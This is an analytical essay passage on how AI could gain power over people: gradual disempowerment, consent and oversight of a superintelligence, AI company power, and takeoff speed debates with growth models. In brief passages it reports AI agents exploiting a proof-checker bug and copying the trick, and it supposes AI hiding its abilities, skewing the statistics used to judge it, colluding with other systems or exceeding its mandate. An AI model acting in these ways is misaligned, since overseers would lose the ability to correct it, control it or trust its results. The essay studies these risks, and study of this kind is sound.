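Competition between firms is part of a broader argument that Kulveit and his co-authors made in 2025 under the name gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises their argument before criticising it. On this view, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes better than human experts at the work that keeps each of them going. Nobody has to stage a coup, and AI doesn't have to improve suddenly. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

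1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, and make and pass on ideas.
2. AI becomes able to do more and more of this, and organisations that use it outdo those that don't.
3. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to look after them.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others.
5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

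When AI takes over their jobs, workers lose their wages and their power to strike, and managers lose their say in what to produce. People could live on shares or government payments instead, but they would depend on other people or machines to respect their property or keep paying them.

States have often funded schools and health care partly because healthy, literate people pay more tax and make better soldiers. A government that could tax automated firms and rely on automated administrators would have less need for public support. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that AI would run such a state effectively but citizens would have no real part in it.

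Culture is a less obvious way for AI to gain power. People have always written the songs, sermons and news that shape what other people want, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended not to spread far. AI could produce most of this material and learn which human weaknesses make it popular. People might then come to think it natural, or even admirable, to leave decisions to machines.

These changes could reinforce each other. Automated firms could pay for lobbying, new laws could let machines take more jobs, and machine-made culture could make both seem normal. In the most extreme version of this scenario, Kulveit and his co-authors compare people to cattle on an industrial farm. Unlike a farm, though, this future might have no one in charge. Many institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without any AI having decided that they should, so humans could lose power without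 anyone dominating them.

Step 3 is the weakest. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of it, since their governments can raise money without taxing most of their people. Several of them are harsh autocracies, but Norway, which already had strong courts, parties and unions when it found oil in 1969, remained a generous democracy. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people they don't strictly need, at least for some decades, if people have already built ways to hold them to account. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people at all.

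### Can people take the power back?

The obvious objection is that people would stop AI from gaining power this way. Voters can elect a party that promises to reverse it, owners can replace a company's managers, and courts can strike down an unlawful decision. Presidents and billionaires also have a selfish reason not to hand their power to machines, since they generally want to keep it. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where this was leading and change course if the answer was bad.

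Jedlička also criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out opposition. They describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers and farm labourers were. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Jedlička doubts this because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.

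Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but people might not win the conflict. The machine-breakers failed to stop the spread of threshing machines. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose income depends on AI and who would defend it against those it had impoverished. A government that had automated its security forces would also have much less to fear from a revolt. Differences between countries would help most if the cautious ones could compete successfully with the others, but according to the argument from competition, they couldn't.

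Asking AI for advice may not be enough either. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that researchers know how to build powerful AI that people can switch off, and that AI systems broadly do what their users want and don't scheme against them. It argues that humans could still lose power permanently. This is plausible, partly because some systems may be built without a safe off switch even if researchers know how to make one, and partly because whoever controls the switch may benefit greatly from leaving the system on.

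Some people propose giving everyone a personal AI that would negotiate and vote in their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an online discussion, argues that rich people could afford faster, smarter and more numerous representatives, and that people who supervised theirs less would gain an advantage over careful people. One reply accepts that representatives would not be enough by themselves but says they would help more than this suggests. They would probably help most where the law limited what anyone's AI could do, so that careful people weren't at a disadvantage.

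Delegated power also becomes harder to take back over time. Suppose a city lets AI run its water system, and the human engineers retire without training successors. The council can still vote to end the arrangement, but the city might then have no water. People can keep a legal right long after they have lost the practical ability to use it. Britain's monarch must still approve every new law, for example, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Parliament's rise, however, involved a civil war, the beheading of one king and the overthrow of another. People who are losing power to AI may also notice and fight.

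### When does consent count?

Under the definition used here, people consent only while they could withhold their cooperation. The city council consents to the AI in the first year, when the council could still rehire its engineers. Thirty years later, the council may have no practical way to refuse, even though the law hasn't changed and nobody has broken a promise. An AI can therefore gain power through people's consent without needing that consent to keep it.

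People may also be unable to tell whether they should withdraw their consent. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. He tests this on a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Humans can override the system and must regularly renew its mandate, and it at least tries to do its job. He finds that it still fails at least four of six conditions for acceptable authority because of the gap in ability itself. Its job would keep growing, and too much would depend on a single system, though better institutions might fix these two failures. Citizens also couldn't follow the reasons for its decisions or effectively contest them, and he thinks these two failures call for new political theory.

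His comparison with central banks shows how much oversight depends on understanding. Elected politicians let a central bank set interest rates but keep it accountable. The bank publishes minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. These checks work separately, so one can fail without the others failing. If the minutes are vague, for example, legislators can still ask hard questions and see for themselves whether inflation is on target.

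Rost argues that these checks would fail together if the overseers couldn't understand what they were overseeing. Published reasons would mean nothing to them, they couldn't judge the answers to their questions, and they wouldn't know when to replace the system. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of three checks misses a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If all three depend on one expert who fails to understand the system 20% of the time, they all miss the abuse 20% of the time, and adding a fourth check that relied on the same expert would not help.

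An AI could gain power without seizing it. Rost describes legislators who see that the system does its first job better than people did and sensibly give it another. They authorise each extension democratically, and human institutions are left with very little to do. An emergency could have the same effect faster if the AI exceeded its mandate, solved the problem and received approval afterwards.

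One reply is that people often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Few patients understand surgery, but they can find out how many of a surgeon's patients survive. Rost thinks judging by results is the most promising way to make such an authority legitimate. But he worries that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and that it might influence the statistics people used to judge it. Patients can also rely on other surgeons to spot a bad one, whereas a superintelligence would have no human peers. Other AI systems could check it, and Rost allows that several systems with different goals might do better than one. That would depend on the systems not siding with each other, and the agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face attack makes this harder to assume.

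Rost's conclusion also depends on why the AI would be hard to understand. Better tools could solve much of the problem if people merely lacked the means to inspect its reasoning, but not if no human could follow that reasoning even with perfect tools. He thinks a superintelligence's reasoning would likely be impossible for humans to follow, but he has no experiment to show it, and a very capable system might be good at explaining itself.

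A more basic objection is that he assumes his conclusion. He takes his conditions from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, and applies them to something he has defined as beyond their understanding. He answers that the conditions give mixed verdicts on existing institutions, so they aren't rigged to fail everything. That is true, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence must meet them to rule well. His argument does show that people living under one could not give or refuse consent in the way democracies expect, which is enough for this section's question.

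### The power that companies already have

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that talk of future machine rulers hides the power that AI companies hold now. He describes the prophecy of superintelligence as "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He says executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity, while racing to build it, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it, which helps them raise enormous sums and makes ordinary regulation look petty.

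He thinks much of this consent comes from the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. If it is coming anyway, asking whether anyone should build it seems pointless, and slowing down seems only to let a less careful rival win. Investors and researchers then flock to the companies that make the prediction, which makes it more likely to come true. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to be talking about their own power.

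His best example is the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in November 2023. OpenAI's board used its legal authority to remove him, citing concerns about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI but had no formal control over its board, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Other people's money and loyalty kept the board from enforcing a decision it had the legal right to make, with no superintelligence involved.

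O'Sullivan argues that debating hypothetical machines takes attention away from the harm that existing systems do. Handheld devices dictate the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers. Low-paid workers, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them out. In his view, these are political problems that people could begin to solve now.

The essay is more convincing about who benefits from the talk than about whether the talk is true. A company can profit from a correct warning. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same warning, though they don't sell AI and want companies to stop building superintelligence. O'Sullivan complains that the talk helps companies avoid regulation, but also that governments have aimed their strictest rules at the largest and most advanced models. Those models belong to the same companies, so the talk seems to have brought them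 stricter rules too. He gives examples of neglected harms but doesn't measure how much attention they would have received otherwise.

Even so, he identifies something often left out of the argument about machines. If AI gains power through persuasion, markets or delegation, it will probably do so first through companies that people own. Those companies are already gaining influence with the agreement of investors and customers, but of few voters. His view of what citizens need to know is also more hopeful than Rost's. He says they can decide whether the police should use AI to predict crime without knowing how the software works, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. That seems right for deciding whether to adopt a system, but checking what it does afterwards takes more knowledge.

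His suggested remedies include giving workers a say over the software that manages them, putting some computing power under public ownership, and letting citizens' assemblies decide on contentious uses of AI. He would also require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. This rule would restrain both a company using AI to gain power and an AI gaining power through a company, as long as the people enforcing it could still understand the evidence.

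## How could human-level AI become superintelligent, and who expects it to be quick?

If AI stayed near the human level for decades, people would have time to learn how to control it, whether it sought power by force or with their consent. They will have much less time if step 2 is true and human-level AI soon leads to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, new methods, large groups of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one may help with the others.

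### What can a program do that a brain can't?

Programs have some advantages over brains, and these grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues list six:

- A program can take in several books in seconds, and could act just as quickly with the right sensors and machines.
- Faster chips let it think faster, and more chips let it pursue many lines of thought at once.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise much of the internet.
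- It can move to a better computer.
- Its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, pause it, or restore it from a backup.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, for instance by averaging the changes that experience makes to each copy's network.

Programs have disadvantages too. Brains may be able to compute with less energy. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people also benefit from communicating slowly. Because they can take in and pass on so little information, they have to form compact ideas about how the world works, which a machine without that limit may never need to do.

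### How fast is effective compute growing?

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the computing, a laboratory's chips become worth twice as much to it. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends of roughly the past decade:

- A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year.
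- Spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5 times each year.
- Algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year.

Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. People could then run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are humans.

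Each of the three numbers is uncertain. By some estimates, algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise the combined growth factor to 22.5. The spending trend can't last the decade. If spending began at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5 times annually, it would pass $950 trillion after ten years, several times what the world now produces in a year. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, unless they also slowed for lack of money. Genewein and colleagues use a figure of 4 for how many times cheaper running AI becomes each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

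Ten times as much effective compute may not make AI ten times as intelligent. If each step up in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then growing it tenfold a year brings one step a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will also grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or anything in between.

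### Bigger models

Scaling means training larger models on more data and using more computing power on each problem. Performance has often improved with scale along predictable curves, so this is the only one of the four routes for which forecasters have past data to extrapolate. If the curves continued well past the human level, developers could reach superintelligence without a fundamentally new idea.

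A shortage of training data could slow the move from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, high-quality human text will run out later this decade. AI can generate more text, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, avoided this problem when it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of those games determine who won, so each game gave it reliable feedback. AI-generated data should therefore help more in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, than in diplomacy, where nobody can reliably score the outcome.

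Money, energy and chips could also run short. Larger systems need to move more data between chips, and the chips may sit idle until it arrives.

More computing also helps with some problems much more than others. Even the strongest chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. They win because they are good at choosing which moves to examine, and a program without that ability would gain little from a faster computer. Scaling may therefore have to be combined with new methods.

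### New methods

Today's systems mostly stop learning when their developers finish training them. They also struggle with very long tasks and plan unreliably. Researchers are trying to fix these weaknesses by adding to the present design, for example with better memory. A paradigm shift would be a larger change, such as a new kind of network or a system that learned mainly by acting instead of by reading. It might improve AI's abilities suddenly, especially if the new method needed far less data. But nobody can predict when such a discovery will come, so this route could be very fast or produce nothing for decades.

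Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suggests a deeper obstacle, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. AI systems inherit human concepts by learning from human writing, but they may be unable to form new concepts from raw experience. He imagines training a modern model on as much text as now, but with only the science known before Newton. Without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation, the model seems very unlikely to be able to work out general relativity. If Lerchner is right, single systems might level off near human ability, and further progress might have to wait for slow physical experiments.

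The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because no person living in 1650 could have worked out general relativity either, and humanity took more than 250 years to do it. We would need to know how long a million fast systems with access to laboratories would take, which the thought experiment doesn't show.

Recent mathematics is some evidence that AI can go beyond what people have already written. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) reports that AI has produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems. He also reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has since proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, and that others have verified the proof. But human mathematicians posed both problems, and a computer can check a proof without an experiment, so AI might be very good at this kind of work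 and still poor at finding new concepts in raw data.

### Large groups of AI systems

The third route to superintelligence is through many AI systems working together, none of which has to be much cleverer than a person. Developers might run millions of human-level systems, each many times faster than a human. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. The systems could divide a problem among themselves and specialise, as the staff of a research institute do. Developers could organise such groups deliberately, or the groups might grow out of markets in which AI systems buy and sell services.

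AI groups might avoid some of the problems that slow large human organisations. The head of a big company hears about most of its work through several layers of managers, who leave things out. An AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee.

Human groups benefit from both the number and the variety of their workers, but copies of one AI system may not add variety. Genewein and colleagues say that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. If a system has a blind spot, 10,000 copies of it may all miss the same mistake. A false idea could also spread quickly among agents that trust one another.

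Some work can't be divided among workers. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, extra workers can never make the project more than ten times faster. Thinking faster would shorten those steps unless they involve waiting for cells to grow or a factory to open.

### AI that improves AI

The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues think could take three forms. AI could improve its own design, including its code, training methods and chips. It could produce proofs, tools and other data from which later systems learn. Groups of AI systems could also specialise and use the resources this saves to specialise further. Humans have benefited from specialising too, since Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food.

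Weak versions of the loop already exist, because AI helps write research code and design chips. The loop will accelerate if the AIs doing the research improve faster than their problems get harder.

Research seems to get harder as a field matures. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, people could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. They acknowledge that this growth rate includes extra spending. On a fixed budget, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year and the same increase would take about two years, still far quicker than training people.

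But this reply covers only the thinking involved in research. AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments, which compete with them for chips, and for factories to build better hardware.

Another obstacle is that developers can improve a system only if they can tell whether the new version is better, which becomes difficult once AI is more capable than the people judging its work. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott but had no power to stop it. A self-improvement loop with a faulty test could produce AI that gets better at passing the test without getting better at anything else.

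People could also deliberately slow all four routes, perhaps after a serious accident. Genewein and colleagues expect competition between companies and countries to work against a slowdown. They don't claim to know how much any of these obstacles would matter.

### When does takeoff begin?

How long takeoff lasts depends on when we say it starts, and AI doesn't reach human level at everything at once. It can already produce mathematics that no human had managed, but it is still weak at planning and learning on the job. As section 1 explained, a system that matched the median person at the tasks it does worst would be far ahead at many others.

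Suppose AI becomes able to do all AI research in 2028, reaches human level in 2031 when it learns the last ordinary human skill, and becomes superintelligent in 2032. Takeoff lasts one year if we count from human-level AI, but four years if we count from 2028. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every date and still appear to disagree about whether takeoff would be quick.

Uneven abilities can therefore make takeoff look short, because much of the progress towards superintelligence happens before AI counts as human-level. They can also delay superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability at virtually everything. The self-improvement loop can start before then, since an AI that couldn't run a shop might still be an excellent AI researcher.

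### One machine or a whole economy?

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow from building an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought people would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. His argument is a reason to expect repeated improvement, but we can't infer from it how long each redesign would take.

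In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how quickly human-level AI could become superintelligent. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that recounts the debate, says Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. He thought extra computing power and the AI's own discoveries would quickly put one system far ahead of everyone else.

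Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines made railways possible, and railways made other things possible, but industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment. He thought AI would improve through many inventions in many places. Firms would sell and copy these inventions, so the whole economy would speed up, and no single project would grow much faster than the rest.

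Hanson also expected the first human-level AI to be a software copy of a human brain. That now looks unlikely, because language models have advanced much faster than brain copying. But his argument about shared inventions doesn't depend on it, and Yann LeCun still makes a similar one. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to extract the premises of arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews. One of LeCun's premises was that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people can never be sure of controlling superintelligence, agreed about what AI can do now, and both considered human extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

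In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into fast, moderate and slow, and considered a slow one the least likely. One of his reasons was that the effort going into AI research could jump once AI did most of it. If the problems didn't become harder at the same rate, progress would speed up.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and he expected it to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which is the test described in section 1. But he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

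Christiano argued mainly that people can usually build a slightly worse but still useful version of an invention a little earlier. Ships, computers and chess programs all improved in many small steps. He therefore expected AI to transform the economy noticeably before AI became powerful enough to transform it overnight.

Yudkowsky replied that steady progress on one measure can have sudden effects. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Few people would care when it went from 5 to 15, but going from 66 to 200 would have huge effects. Early progress might also have little effect on the economy if regulators kept useful AI off the market, or if the AI hid its abilities.

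He also pointed to human evolution. Our brains differ from those of chimpanzees mostly in size, yet only we have built nuclear reactors. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed a small change that would have made them much better at both. He expected AI companies to find such changes early because they want their products to be useful. This is a good answer where companies can measure what they want, but they could still miss an ability their tests didn't cover.

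The two also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in the multiplication rate determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If a reactor starts with 1,000 free neutrons and each generation has 0.999 times as many as the last, practically none will remain after 10,000 generations. If each has 1.001 times as many, there will be about 22 million.

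The essay's author doubts that the comparison fits, because neutrons disappear but an AI can keep every improvement it finds. Any AI that can go on finding improvements is already past the threshold, so what matters is how long each improvement takes.

Christiano has so far been right that a mediocre stage would come first, since AI has helped with AI research for several years. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that the final stage could be very short. The two eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. That is mild evidence that Yudkowsky was better at anticipating sudden progress, but it has little bearing on what happens after human-level AI.

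### Davidson's model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson tried to calculate the speed of takeoff instead of relying on analogies. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. The takeoff discussed here, from human-level AI to superintelligence, begins roughly where his ends.

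Davidson's best guess was that training AI for all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers would increase effective compute by that much.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, in a simple model | About 8 |
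| Growing human investment, with more bottlenecks | About 12 |
| The same, with AI speeding up research and the economy | About 5 |
| Median after allowing for uncertainty about the inputs | About 3 |

The uncertainty remained large. A tenth of the simulations took less than about ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years.

Davidson separately estimated that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. Algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to multiply the research effort on them by more than ten. If progress rose in proportion, there would be ten doublings in a year, making algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. Davidson recognises that progress would rise by less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some tasks must wait for others. He also uses a lower standard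 for superintelligence than Genewein and colleagues do, requiring it to greatly surpass human professionals but not to beat tens of thousands of experts working together.

The model measures AI ability on a single scale, so it can't easily represent an AI that is better at some tasks than others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says this unevenness is the main reason takeoff might last longer than five years. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, most of it in farming, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's tasks using memory and speed, and then get stuck.

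Takeoff would be faster, though, if human-level AI were easier to build than he assumed. When he assumed that training it would take 100,000 times less computing, his estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%. His model's median date for human-level AI was 2043. By his reasoning, people who now expect it much sooner should also expect a quicker takeoff.

Even with a three-year takeoff, he expected obedient AI to take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks.

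### Where the disagreement stands now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on how long people take to adopt an invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades as organisations learn to use it and regulators restrict it where mistakes are dangerous. This is a strong argument against sudden change in hospitals or factories, but a weaker one against sudden change inside an AI company, which can start using a new system the day it finishes training. Besides questioning the speed, they doubt that AI could greatly surpass people at many important tasks.

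James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in 2026, accept the idea of an intelligence explosion but expect it to be social. They think intelligence has always grown through interaction, and that the next leap will come from many people and AI agents working together, not from one machine rewriting itself. This resembles both Hanson's economy and the group route in *From AGI to ASI*. Such an explosion could still be quick, because developers can add a million agents far faster than a country can raise a million workers.

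In November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams argued that sceptics should separate the direction of AI from its speed and scale. He thinks their best arguments could show that self-improvement will be slower than enthusiasts expect, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, but that they don't refute the claim that AI is heading towards superintelligence. Williams leans towards the sceptics, partly because changes this large and fast are rare, but he admits that enthusiasts have often forecast better. In a 2022 tournament, for example, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it achieved.

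Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought full automation of AI research could easily be several months to several years away. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that it might then take only six months to make more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

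By November, Christiano was giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arriving within a year, if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel, 2026). His 2018 estimate, also one in three, was about the shape of takeoff rather than its date.

Christiano, one of the best-known opponents of Yudkowsky's view that takeoff will be sudden, now takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is months away. He may still be a gradualist, since he always expected AI to speed up research a little before it sped it up a lot, and he now thinks the later stages could be close. But he also predicted that world output would double over four years before it began doubling faster, and it is nowhere near that pace. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the slower doubling might never happen, though it still could if businesses took several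 years to put the new machines to work. His warning is one expert's judgement, and he describes the evidence about the feedback loop as very uncertain.

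## When would AI self-improvement speed up, and when would it stall?

AI self-improvement speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Economists describe this with a short equation, and most disputes about an intelligence explosion are about one of the numbers in it or something it leaves out.

### The growth equation

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI that can do everything its human researchers do. Let A be the efficiency of its software, so that when A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Two things then change:

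- Twice as many researchers do less than twice as much useful work, because they sometimes duplicate each other's efforts. Their output rises by a factor of 2^λ (2 to the power lambda), where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, output rises about 1.6 times.
- Ideas are harder to find, so the same amount of research raises A by a smaller percentage than before. The percentage shrinks by a factor of 2^β (2 to the power beta). If β is 0.4, it becomes about 1.3 times smaller.

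The percentage growth rate of A therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), which is about 1.2 in this example. Because A is now twice as large, the amount added to it each year changes by twice that factor, or 2^(1 + λ − β). The same thing happens at every doubling, which gives the equation:

rate of increase of A = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The constant k sets the starting pace and depends partly on how many chips the company has. In the original version, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the researchers are human.

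If λ equals β, then r is 1. The extra researchers make up for the extra difficulty, and A grows by the same percentage every year, like savings that earn compound interest. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage rises each year, and in the equation A approaches infinity at a specific date.

The table shows A when it starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

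| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 2,150 |
| 3 years 3 months | 12 | 26 | 220,000 |
| 3 years 4 months | 13 | 28 | No finite value |

The three cases look similar after one year, so only very accurate early measurements could tell them apart. Two years later, one company's software is 2,150 times as efficient as when it started, while another's is only ten times as efficient.

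The pace also depends on k. If r is 0.8 but k is 2, A reaches about 52 after three years, compared with 20 for a company with r = 1 and k = 1. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that self-improvement is feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. In this model, AI research can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, or move very fast without ever crossing it.

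### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The asymptote appears because the equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In reality, a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can do any research. The time this takes is the generation time.

Suppose r is still 1.3 but the loop turns only once every six months, adding 0.5A^1.3 each time. A is 1.5 after the first turn, about 2.3 after the second, and about 26 after three years, compared with 2,150 when improvements feed back continuously. If the loop turned every three months, A would be about 66 after three years. Growth in the six-month loop keeps accelerating, and A passes 2,400 after five years. But it has no vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of turns can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

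In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proves a general version of this result. Growth can reach an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the tenth turn takes a tenth of a year, the hundredth a hundredth of a year, and so on, the first ten turns take about 2.9 years and the first thousand about 7.5. The total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If each turn instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into twice the length of the first. A would then reach infinity even if each turn added only 1 to it, so the size of each improvement hardly matters.

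The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a series in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. He imagined AI taking over the research that made this possible, so that each doubling also doubled the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one, the next six months, and so on, and all the doublings together would take four years.

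On this schedule, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If each doubling in Solomonoff's series had to take at least three months, computing speed would soon settle into doubling four times a year. Growth would then be exponential, with no asymptote, but computers would still become 16 times as fast every year.

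Some loops are already very short. An AI can rewrite the software that feeds it instructions and tools in seconds, whereas designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. But the fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Cunningham and Shetty, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), similarly argue that AI agents will find it hard to improve the main stage of training, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Agents can try thousands of prompts much more cheaply.

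Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. AI would gradually take over research, which would shorten the time between AI generations and make growth accelerate. Once that time stopped shrinking, growth would continue at a fast but steady percentage rate. Growth would then level off as the AI approached some limit, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. That limit could be far below the highest possible intelligence, and the process might stall before reaching it because of a weakness in the AI that began it.

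None of this makes self-improvement safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, people would still face a decade's worth of progress every year. How quickly governments need to react therefore depends less on whether there is an asymptote than on how short the generation time can get. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

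### More researchers or better ones?

In the equation, A measures efficiency. When A doubles, the company gets twice as many AI researchers, but they are no smarter than before. Ord therefore says that such models describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the efficiency explosion as a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

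Modelling intelligence directly is hard because it has no agreed scale. In chess, for example, programs have gained Elo points at a fairly steady rate, which makes their progress look linear. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress looks exponential if we measure the odds. Both scales are valid, so two people could look at the same history of AI and disagree about whether it was accelerating, simply because they had chosen different units.

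Whether an asymptote exists depends much less on the choice of units, but some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. One example is how long an AI can work before it makes a mistake. If the AI becomes perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, this time becomes infinite, even though its score has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests but might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

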